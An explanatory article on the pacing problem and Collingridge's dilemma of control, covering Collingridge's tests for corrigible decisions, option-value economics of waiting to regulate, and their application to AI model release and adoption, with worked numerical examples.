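# The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma: is slow AI regulation a failure or a virtue?

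## What are the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma?

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are two ideas about why governments find it hard to regulate a new technology at the right time. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is the claim that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once people know them. Both ideas predate today's artificial intelligence (AI) and now come up in debates about how fast governments should regulate it. Some think slow AI regulation is a failure because it leaves the public exposed to harm, while others think it is a virtue because it keeps legislators from committing to rules for something they do not yet understand.

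Each idea can be used to argue for or against faster regulation. Campaigners for faster rules can cite the pacing problem as evidence that law has fallen behind and must speed up. Opponents can cite it as evidence that a rule written this year will be out of date next year, so legislators should write few of them. People who fear losing control of a technology quote Collingridge on how it becomes harder to change over time, while people who fear clumsy rules quote him on how little is known about a technology's effects early on. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield describes a common argument that lawyers and judges must wait, often for years, until a technology matures, because law made too early will be a mistake.

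### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's development, people could still control it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The dilemma therefore combines an early information problem with a later power problem.

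Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that Collingridge drew partly on the history of the car. In 1900 Americans had registered only about 8,000 motor vehicles. Petrol engines still competed with steam and electric ones, and no city was designed for driving. A legislature could easily have steered the car's development in almost any direction, but the information problem left it with no good reason to prefer one direction to another. Smog, the haze that sunlight makes from exhaust fumes, appears only when many cars run in one place, so inspecting 8,000 vehicles scattered across a continent would not have revealed it.

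By 1910 registrations had reached nearly half a million, and they kept climbing. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a case study from Australia's learned academies, describes how mass adoption locked the car in, along with the roads, car parks and repair facilities that came with it. Once smog had made the harm plain, cleaning up the car meant changing something that millions of commuters and a large industry relied on. This is the power problem. It arises through entrenchment, in which a technology becomes hard to change because people, firms and other systems depend on it. Part of the difficulty is physical, since a city's roads can't be rebuilt quickly. Part is political, since, as Parson observes, by this stage a technology has gathered groups with an interest in keeping it, and they resist change.

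On Parson's account, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and adjust their behaviour around it. A regulator therefore can't simply hold the technology back and study it. The widespread use that reveals its effects also makes people dependent on it. A government that keeps cars off the road to avoid entrenchment, for example, also gives up much of what it might have learned from them.

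Collingridge wrote that late control is costly and slow. He did not claim that it is impossible, and Parson thinks historical experience clearly refutes that stronger claim. Early ignorance is also a matter of degree. Parson notes that a new machine may carry familiar risks: a novel engine still burns fuel, and chemists can work out a good deal about its fumes before anyone sells it. The information problem is worst when the harm works in a new way or depends on how people will respond to the technology.

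### The pacing problem

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn described an early version of the pacing problem, which he called "cultural lag", the time customs and institutions take to adjust to a change in material technology. The current version owes much to Larry Downes, a consultant and business writer with legal training. In their business strategy book *Unleashing the Killer App*, Downes and Mui (1998) proposed a "Law of Disruption": "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially."

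They built this law out of two others. Moore's law, in their wording, holds that processing power doubles every eighteen months while cost stays constant, which is about a hundredfold growth in ten years. Metcalfe's law holds that the usefulness of a network grows as the square of the number of its users, so ten times as many telephones make the telephone system a hundred times as useful. Moore's law accounts for the stream of new devices, and Metcalfe's law for the speed at which they spread once enough people have them. Law adapts to each new technology at an "agonizingly slow pace", the book says, and the disruption happens in the widening gap between technology and law.

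By 2009, Downes had added legal systems to the formula, writing in *The Laws of Disruption* that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". In a 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, the American policy researcher Adam Thierer considered this the best explanation of the pacing problem, but added that for Downes it was more of a "pacing benefit". Selby (2010), reviewing the book in *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption*, likewise reports that Downes distrusts government regulation and would leave the internet largely to its own devices. So Downes, one of the people most responsible for the idea, did not think governments should hurry to close the gap.

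In *Dog Bites Man*, Downes (2008) describes law as slow by design. He explains that judges apply old precedents to new facts, and that legislatures deliberate to curb passion and overreaction. On his account, this design works well while society changes gradually but regularly fails when a breakthrough technology arrives.

Legal scholars tend to be more worried. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) devoted a book to the subject, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. In his chapter, Gary Marchant defines the problem as a growing gap between the rate of technological change and the legal management of that change. The two dimensions he identifies are that many legal frameworks rest on a static view of society and technology, and that legal institutions are slowing down. US agencies have to produce more and more analysis before they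 can issue a rule. Courts are no quicker. When a federal appeals court ruled on the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, it was judging conduct from six years earlier, and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

Marchant's textbook example of a static law concerns ozone, a main ingredient of smog. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to impose a graduated series of requirements on states whose air failed the federal ozone standard. It tied these requirements to the standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the stringency and the form of the standard. The requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. This is rule lock-in, in which a law persists after the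 facts or technology behind it have changed. It resembles entrenchment, except that the rule has become hard to change rather than the technology.

The pacing problem covers more than missing rules. Marchant cites a list by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses that also includes uncertainty about how existing law applies to a new technology (such as whether a statute on carriages covers a motor car), existing rules that regulate the technology too heavily or too lightly, and rules that technology has made obsolete. Marchant sees two basic solutions, slowing science down or making law more adaptable, and thinks history makes the first highly unlikely. Marchant also concedes that delay is sometimes preferable, since premature regulation can lock in inferior technical choices. In 2011 Marchant put nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, among the cases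 where delay was preferable, because its direction and risks were still too uncertain for rules.

### Is the dilemma only a restatement of the pacing problem?

Writers often treat the two ideas as one. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that people have also described the timing issue in Collingridge's dilemma as a problem of pacing, and then uses the terms more or less interchangeably. Thierer goes further, writing that the dilemma is "in a sense" "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", but names two differences in the same sentence: Collingridge puts more stress on the social forces that drive a technology forward, and the dilemma implies a solution, which is to control technologies while they are new.

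One way to test the claim is to remove the difference in speed and see whether the dilemma goes away. Suppose the US Congress could pass any law in an afternoon. In 1900, its members still wouldn't have known that car exhaust would one day pollute the air of whole cities, so they wouldn't have known what to legislate. By 1960, they could have ordered cleaner engines within a day, but tens of millions of older cars would still have been on the road, and refineries, suburbs and jobs would still have depended on them. Faster procedure gets a law passed sooner but does little to reduce the cost of complying with it.

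If Congress had instead foreseen smog perfectly in 1900 but taken thirty years to pass a bill, the law would have arrived when Americans already owned more than twenty million cars. Congress would have had a pacing problem but no information problem, and faster lawmaking would have solved it.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law, so fast enough lawmaking would solve it. The Collingridge dilemma is that regulators know too little about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they know more, it is entrenched. Faster lawmaking helps only partly with this. A quick legislature can act as soon as evidence of the effects appears, before the technology becomes more entrenched, but it can't produce that evidence.

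Thierer does point to a real overlap between the two problems. One of the causes Thierer gives for the pacing problem is that citizens rapidly absorb new tools into daily life, which is also how entrenchment begins. Ignorance can also make law late. Demos Helsinki attributes the slow start of governance for blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, partly to how little anyone knew early on. A law may therefore be late because procedure was slow or because the facts came in slowly, and procedural reform can help only with the first. Anyone who complains that the law on some technology is ten years behind needs to say which of these happened.

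The "implicit solution" is harder to find in Collingridge. Thierer attributes it mainly to later scholars of science and technology, who in Thierer's view favour the precautionary principle, the rule that developers should prove an innovation harmless before they may use it. But the information problem is an objection to such early control, because regulators do not yet know enough to justify it. Collingridge's own remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, focus more on keeping options open and making mistakes easy to correct.

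### Rules before and after harm, and the spread of a technology

Both ideas are about the timing of rules, which can be measured relative to the harm they address. Andrew Askland, in the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, observes that legislation and regulation try to give guidance before the fact, while courts sort out difficulties after it. A brake standard for new cars is made before harm and binds every manufacturer, including those whose cars would never have hurt anyone. A court that makes a careless driver pay an injured pedestrian applies a rule after harm, when the victim and cause are known. Many laws fall in between. A speed limit passed after a decade of road deaths comes too late for the people who died but can still protect people who drive afterwards.

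The information problem is most acute for rules made before harm occurs. Rules made afterward can draw on more evidence, but by then the technology may be entrenched. Lawsuits also work better for some harms than others, because a pedestrian hit by a car can usually identify it, while someone whose lungs were damaged by smog can't identify which cars contributed.

The other reference point is diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from the growth of what it can do. Downes's formula blurs the two, since Moore's law describes capability and Metcalfe's law helps to explain adoption. The car of 1910 was a better machine than the car of 1900, but there were also about sixty times as many on American roads, and it was the increase in numbers that led to car parks and, eventually, smog. Technologies become entrenched as they spread, so even a very capable one is still easy to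 change if nobody has bought it.

In AI, the distinction matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarising a medical paper, so its developer cannot list its uses in advance. The frontier is also hard to define in a statute, because a model that belongs to it this year may be unremarkable the next. And a developer can train a model with striking new abilities before anyone outside the company has used it. A law passed at that point can be late relative to the model's capabilities but early relative to its diffusion.

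## What did Collingridge think should be done?

People cite Collingridge to support both acting early and waiting. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a paper on how well countries are prepared for the possibility of conscious AI, uses the dilemma to argue that governments should build institutions for that possibility now, before anyone has proof that an AI is conscious. Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people could find and fix easily. He opposed banning a technology early because a ban requires a forecast of the harm it will do, and he thought such forecasts fail. He also opposed waiting until the harm is plain, because that gives the technology time to become entrenched.

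### Deciding under ignorance

As Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Collingridge believed that most attempts to escape the dilemma had focused on the information problem and tried to predict better. In Bayesian decision theory, for example, a planner lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each a probability and a value, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Collingridge thought this hopeless for a new technology, because nobody can complete the list. A planner in 1908 could not have given a probability to smog from car exhaust if nobody had thought of it. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their odds.

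Forecasts have failed badly even for technologies that experts knew well. The US Energy Information Administration expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, but actual capacity was 98 gigawatts. The agency had expected almost 700 of the 1,200 gigawatts to be added during the 1990s, when capacity fell slightly.

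Collingridge based his outlook on the fallibilism of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never be certain they are right and that science advances by exposing errors. He applied this to policy, attacking what he called the justificationist model, in which a decision counts as rational only if the people making it can fully justify it. Horner, another critic of this model, points out that every choice concerns the future, but full information exists only about the past. Genus and Stirling add that the demand for justification pressures officials to play down what they don't know. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to assume they might be wrong and to arrange to find out soon if they were.

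### What makes a decision easy to correct

Collingridge judged a decision by what would happen if it turned out to be wrong. He called a decision corrigible if a mistake in it would do little damage, and if people could discover the mistake and undo the damage quickly and cheaply. (In AI safety, the word instead describes an AI system that accepts correction.)

Collingridge had several related tests for decisions about technology. One is control cost, the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate it in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them loses less money. Another is sensitivity to error, which is low if people can find and remedy a wrong choice quickly, and if choosing wrongly rather than rightly would "make little difference to the final pay-off". A third is whether a decision keeps options open, meaning that several technologies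 are available and society does not rely on any one of them.

A made-up example shows how the tests work. Suppose an electricity company expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts over ten years. It can order one large power station for $1,000 million, or add 100-megawatt units as needed for $120 million each. If the forecast is right, the small units cost $1,200 million, $200 million more than the large station. If demand grows by only 400 megawatts, the company can stop after four small units and spend $480 million, while the large station would still cost $1,000 million. The company gives up some economies of scale to be able to stop. Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually costs more in this way.

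Collingridge's preference for small steps owed much to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote about "muddling through" in 1959. Lindblom argued that governments do best when they make small changes to what already exists, while the people affected keep bargaining and adjusting to one another. This helps prevent the worst mistakes of central planning, and small changes can still add up to a large one. Collingridge's rule for technology was to avoid decisions that nobody can take in small steps. He also thought that learning by trial and error requires "mutual co-ordination between disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". Vetoes make it harder to start a bad project, but a group that profits from the project could also use its veto to block corrections.

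### What gets in the way

Later writers usually quote Collingridge on entrenchment, but he named several other obstacles, which Genus and Stirling think the modern literature on responsible innovation tends to overlook.

One is competition between firms or between countries. Once rivals agree on which technology will prevail, they compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. Another is the dogmatism of experts, who in his view tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commission their work. Genus and Stirling mention the "Kehoe" problem, named after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When a few people dominate a field, outsiders have little chance of catching such an error. Collingridge thought policymakers should expect experts to disagree, and he saw nothing wrong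 with scientists acting as advocates for rival positions.

Large projects are also slow and expensive to correct, though they may be efficient once they are running. Collingridge's warning signs of this inflexibility were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Collingridge and Margetts examined the computerisation of the British social security system and argued that large government computing projects can be just as inflexible, even though programmers can rewrite software.

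Electricity planning suffered from what Collingridge called the hedging circle. A planner has to order large power stations years before anyone needs them, without knowing future demand. Running short of electricity seems much worse than having too much, so the planner forecasts high demand. The company then builds enough stations to meet the forecast. Households and firms respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, perhaps by installing electric heating. Demand rises towards the forecast, which now looks correct, and the planner makes the next forecast high too.

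The circle also distorts the comparison with other options. Because the planner measures error as failure to meet the forecast demand, insulating houses or building small local generators looks riskier than building another large station, even though some of that demand would not appear unless the large station were built.

The record supports part of this account. According to Corporate Knights' *Here we go again*, an opinion piece critical of nuclear power, Ontario's electricity utility projected in 1976 that demand would grow by 7 per cent a year, doubling roughly every ten years. It called for 24 new reactors and 18 new coal-fired units by 1997, when it expected peak demand to reach 57,000 megawatts. The actual peak that year was 22,000. The forecast was certainly too high, but the provincial government had stopped the plan, so nobody can say how much demand the extra stations would have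 created. France is a better test because it did build the large reactor fleet it decided on in 1973–4. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, also a critical account, calls the demand forecasts behind that decision unrealistic. It seems that extra supply can encourage consumption without making an inflated forecast come true.

### Objections

Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's advice depends on forecasts Collingridge himself had ruled out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring the air for it or cleaning it up, and those costs determine which option is more corrigible. Nor could anyone know how much to spend on corrigibility, since that depends on how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. In the power station example, the small units are cheaper on average only if the forecast has less than about a 72 per cent chance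 of being right. Under the kind of ignorance Collingridge describes, the company cannot estimate that chance.

Collingridge had addressed part of this in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what it will encounter. Croy objected that people build technologies to achieve goals, and flexibility is worth sacrificing other things for only if it helps with those goals. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be better. Both have a point. The tests can often rank options, since anyone can see before construction starts that a dam will be harder to undo than a pump, but deciding how much to sacrifice for the more flexible option requires at least a rough forecast. Croy would settle for including some corrigible options among those under development,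 and notes that ignorance is rarely total. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, warn that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might mean developing no new technologies. They also question whether there is so little to assess at the start. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the beginning, they argue, so people can debate its purposes and potential before they know its consequences.

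Genus and Stirling report that other critics accused Collingridge of separating technology too sharply from society, as if a controller could stand outside a technology and steer it. He replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". His list of obstacles partly supports this, since competition and expert dogmatism are social. But his reply does not settle who should steer. Collingridge wanted to give a say to people whom decision-makers usually leave out, but he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could influence more powerful firms and ministries. Genus and Stirling think that later writers have not solved this either. People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, points out that those who judge a new technology are unsure both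 what its effects will be and which values to apply.

Genus and Stirling see a further tension with problems such as climate change, which seem to require urgent and very large changes. They suggest that many small steps might add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains.

### Applying the tests to AI

Croy applied these ideas to AI in 1996, when comparing two designs for teaching software. One would make decisions for teachers, and the other would give teachers information to make their own. Croy judged the second design more corrigible, because teachers can adapt quickly when students or circumstances change unexpectedly.

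AI developers today have to choose how to release a model. A company can keep the model on its own computers and offer it as an online service, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy and run it. With an online service, the company can watch for misuse, change the model for every user at once, or withdraw it. It can find a mistake fairly quickly and fix it easily, at least until many customers have built their own products on the service. If the company publishes the weights, it can't see most of what people do with them and can't recall the copies. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. The online service also keeps more options open, because the company can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once it has.

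Publishing a model's weights is hard for the developer to correct, but it can make users' own decisions easier to correct. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions can keep control over the AI they use, lists options an institution might want to preserve after adopting a system, including modifying it, moving to another provider, and ending an application while keeping the underlying service going. A hospital with its own copy of a model can modify it, and can keep running it even if the developer goes out of business, while a hospital that rents an online service depends on the developer's decisions. Collingridge's tests therefore give different results depending on whose decision is being judged, and he left open whose should count.

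The answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Being unable to recall a model matters little if its worst errors are trivial, but if a single misuse could do great and lasting damage, even withdrawing an online service afterwards would come too late. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) makes a similar point about large quantum computers, which could defeat the methods that now keep data secure. Making the computers adaptable would not fully remove that danger, because it comes from what they can do.

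A statute may also prove to be a mistake. Suppose a legislature wrongly bans companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Officials may be slow to discover the mistake, because the ban prevents the releases that would have shown how much good or harm publication does. Meanwhile, researchers and small firms go without models they could have used. Correcting the mistake takes another act of the legislature, and by then some companies may want to keep the ban. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that large established firms are likely to shape the technology rules meant to constrain them, and a firm that sells access to a closed model would have good reason to defend this ban. A law that only required developers to report serious incidents would do better on Collingridge's tests. It would produce evidence, waste relatively little if it proved unnecessary,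 and leave the legislature free to impose a ban later.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the European Union's AI Act as an answer to the dilemma. The paper points to features such as regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test AI systems under official supervision before putting them on the market. Authorities can suspend a test if it reveals a serious danger to health, safety or rights. Sandboxes should make mistakes in AI systems easier to find. They may also show officials where the rules fit badly, but they do not make the Act easier to amend.

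Declining to legislate is also a decision, and it is harder to reverse than it looks. A legislature can always pass a law next year, but the control cost rises as more people come to depend on the technology. If nobody has to report incidents, officials may also take a long time to discover that they should have acted.

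## When is it worth waiting for better information before regulating?

Collingridge preferred decisions that people could easily correct, but he gave no way to work out how much that ease was worth. Economists can calculate it if they assign probabilities to the outcomes, which he thought was hopeless for a new technology. They use the value of waiting, which is the expected gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until people know more.

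The idea comes from the study of investment. Suppose a firm can build a factory for $100 million. The factory will be worth either $160 million or $60 million, with equal probability, and the firm will learn which in a year. Building now brings an expected profit of $10 million. If the firm waits, it builds only in the good case, so it has a 50% chance of a $60 million profit, and its expected profit is $30 million (ignoring a year's interest). Waiting therefore raises the expected profit by $20 million, even though building now is also profitable on average.

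According to the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, quoted in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, this reasoning applies when an investor can't recover all the money after a change of mind, the rewards are uncertain, and the investor has some freedom over timing. A legislature considering a new law is often in the same position. Fagan and Khan summarise a 2004 model by Parisi, Fon and Ghei, in which lawmakers delay to the extent that they can't recover the cost of making the law, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising, and its immediate benefits are small.

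Some of these conditions may not hold for AI. If a system is already hurting people, the immediate benefits of a rule are not small. Uncertainty also doesn't always shrink with time, since a careful study of one model may reveal little about its successor.

### Irreversibility cuts both ways

The environmental version of the argument favours early protection. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that nobody could restore after it was developed. An owner who leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it next year. If people may learn in the meantime that the wild valley is more valuable than they thought, leaving it alone has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. A calculation that uses only average costs and benefits omits this value.

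Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, applied the reasoning to both sides of a regulation. A rule against pollution imposes sunk costs, such as scrubbers that power companies must install and can't resell, and these favour waiting. The rule also brings what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, because it prevents irreversible damage, and this favours acting. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model by Charles Kolstad, faster learning calls for lower emissions now if pollution is permanent and the policy has no sunk costs. If the policy also has sunk costs, uncertainty can call for either higher or lower emissions now.

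A numerical example in Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that the choice between acting now and waiting can be close. A government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the policy, because its benefits of $2.5 billion exceed its cost. But the government does better by $87 million if it waits ten years and adopts the policy only if the damage has risen.

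Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If 1 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year instead of 2 per cent, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by repealing it. But the right to repeal has no value if the government can recover less than 62.5 per cent. The government might then regret the policy but would still do better to keep it, because most of the money has gone and the policy still prevents some damage.

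Pindyck also varied how uncertain the future was. If the damage will become $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but waiting becomes better by $506 million. In the bad case, the government adopts the policy whether or not it waits. In the good case, waiting saves it from spending $2 billion to prevent damage that then falls to $0. He calls this a "good news principle", since only the good case affects the value of waiting. The principle depends on the government still being able to adopt the policy in ten years. If polluters are powerful enough by then to block it, the bad case also affects the value of waiting.

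Waiting can be worthwhile even when the uncertainty never ends. In the 1998 paper, Pindyck assumed that the damage from each ton of pollution fluctuates forever. Under ordinary analysis, the government would adopt the policy once damage reached $16 a ton. If damage fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year and the policy is irreversible, the government should wait until it reaches $32. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later corrected part of the published version but confirmed the solution for cases like this one, where damage rises in proportion to the stock of pollution.

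People on different sides of the AI debate have therefore been able to use option-value reasoning. *The Value of Waiting*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses it to argue that legislators should often wait and see where problems arise. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should support "radical efforts to maximize optionality", or keep as many choices open as possible. Deciding between these positions requires comparing how hard it is to undo a rule with how hard it is to make up for not having one.

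### A worked example

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a technology is harmful. If it is harmful and nobody regulates it, it costs society $40 billion in each of two periods. A rule prevents all the harm but costs $10 billion a period, counting both compliance and lost benefits. After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful. Costs in the two periods count equally.

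Let r be the chance that rule lock-in keeps the legislature from repealing a rule that turns out to be needless. Let q be the chance that, once a rule turns out to be needed, the technology is too entrenched for the legislature to pass it.

If the legislature acts now, the rule costs 10 in the first period. There is a 30 per cent chance that the rule is needed in the second period and costs another 10, which adds 3 to the expected cost. There is a 70 per cent chance that the rule is unnecessary, in which case it costs another 10 only if the legislature can't repeal it.

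Cost of acting now = 10 + (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × r × 10) = 13 + 7r

If the legislature waits, it loses nothing from a rule in the first period but has a 30 per cent chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 12. If the technology proves harmful, the legislature loses 10 in the second period if it passes the rule and 40 if it fails to. If the technology proves harmless, there is no second-period loss.

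Cost of waiting = (0.3 × 40) + 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 40] = 15 + 9q

Acting now is cheaper when 13 + 7r is less than 15 + 9q, or when 7r is less than 2 + 9q.

| r (needless rule stays) | q (needed rule fails) | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 | 15 | Acting |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 15 | Waiting |
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 24 | Acting |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 24 | Acting |
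| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 15.9 | Waiting |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the legislature would compare a permanent rule, which costs 20, with no rule, which costs 24, and choose the rule. But if rules are permanent and the legislature can always pass one later, waiting costs only 15. The value of waiting is the 5 it saves compared with passing the rule now.

With these numbers, waiting is better only if needless rules are much harder to repeal than late rules are to pass. If r and q are equal, acting now is always better. If the legislature can certainly regulate later, waiting is better once r exceeds 2/7 (about 29 per cent). If it can never repeal a rule, acting now is still better once q exceeds 5/9 (about 56 per cent). Estimating r and q in practice requires historical evidence.

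The choice also depends on the chance of harm. Whatever r and q are, waiting costs less if that chance is below about 14 per cent, and acting costs less if it is above 40 per cent. So two people who put the danger from AI at 5 per cent and 60 per cent could agree about how laws get stuck and how technologies become entrenched, and still disagree about whether to regulate now. Both limits assume that harm costs four times as much as the rule, and they would be lower if it cost more.

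### When the rule stops the learning

So far the example has assumed that the legislature learns whether the technology is harmful, whether or not it regulates. A strict rule may prevent this by keeping the technology off the market, where its effects could be observed. The legislature then begins the second period with the same 30 per cent chance of harm. Lifting the rule would cost 12 on average and keeping it costs 10, so the legislature keeps it. Acting now therefore costs 20 in total, and r no longer matters, because the legislature never learns that it has a reason to repeal. Acting beats waiting only if q is above 5/9.

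A rule may also reveal only some of the time whether it is needed. The cost of acting now is then 20 minus 7 times the probability that the legislature both learns whether the rule is needed and can repeal it if it is not. If the legislature is certain to be able to regulate later, acting now is better than waiting only when this probability exceeds 71 per cent. An expiry date does little good if nobody gathers the evidence that would justify letting the law expire.

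An argument for waiting is incomplete unless it explains who will study the technology in the meantime, and how. If nobody does, the legislature will know no more in the second period than it did in the first. It will already have risked 12, and passing the rule for 10 brings the total to 22, which is worse than regulating at the start.

Finally, some harm is permanent. Suppose that a harmful technology, if unregulated in the first period, does irreversible damage of H on top of the 40. This adds 0.3H to the expected loss from waiting. Waiting is then the worse choice once H exceeds about 17, even if the rule stops all learning and the legislature could certainly regulate later. An unnecessary rule can also do permanent damage, for example by delaying a medicine that would have saved lives, and anyone using this argument has to count that loss against regulating early.

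### Models of AI adoption

In economic models of AI, waiting usually means holding back the technology itself, whereas in the worked example it meant leaving the technology unregulated. Holding back the technology may well require an early rule.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, and this learning happens at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

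A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster striking at that moment, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the damage if it can't. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore switch first. As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead and that, if so, it will strike after 20 years on average. They also assume that half of the sectors that have switched would be unable to switch back, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20 per cent chance falls to about 8 per cent. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

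If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The paper's most surprising result is that faster improvement calls for slower adoption. A technology that improves faster would also do more damage in a disaster, and because so much of its benefit lies far in the future, a few years' delay loses little of it. The result depends on the damage being larger than the technology's output. Where the damage would be small, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

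The decades-long delay also depends on how good the new technology is at first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it starts out no better than the old one, so the earliest adopters would gain almost nothing. If it then improves by 2.6 per cent a year, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years under their rule. If it started out more than 25 per cent better, some sectors should switch immediately.

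Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector would correct this. If the government can't manage such a tax, it can still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, a term the EU's AI Act uses instead for supervised testing.

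Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that people learn about a technology's harms without using it, which he calls "lab learning". In his own two-period model, people learn by doing. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it, so it rises from zero with no users to 100% with full adoption.

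In the first case, society can abandon the technology if it proves harmful. The numbers from the worked example fit Gans's model: the technology brings a benefit of 10 a period, which society would forgo under a rule, and does damage of 40 if harmful. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, adoption loses 2 on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the 70 per cent chance of a safe benefit of 10 in the second period is worth 7. The overall expected gain is 5, the same amount by which waiting beat a rule that stopped all learning. Full adoption remains the best choice as long as the chance of harm is below 40 per cent, although a planner who ignored learning would refuse at anything above 25 per cent.

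If society can't abandon the technology once it is adopted, the best policy depends on the planner's initial view. A planner who thinks the benefits outweigh the risk on average should slow adoption, to avoid getting stuck with something harmful. A mildly pessimistic planner, who would otherwise ban the technology, may do best to allow some use to learn whether it is harmful. If the chance of harm in the example is 26 per cent, the planner should let a little under half of potential users adopt in the first period.

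In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a case where some people have to use an AI system before anyone can judge its effects, but a limited test group may be enough. They also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than society is. Under these assumptions, the regulator should let everyone have the system at once when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is high, the regulator should require a test on a limited number of users, then either approve wider release or order the system withdrawn. They mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, as a real example of a developer limiting access to learn about risks.

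A version of the worked example shows why testing is attractive. Suppose the regulator lets a tenth of potential users have the technology, and this is enough to reveal the truth. In the first period, restricting everyone else causes a loss of 9, and the expected harm among the users is 1.2. If the regulator can freely lift the restriction afterwards, the second period adds 3. The total loss is then 13.2, compared with 20 under a rule that stops all learning and at least 15 if the technology is left unregulated.

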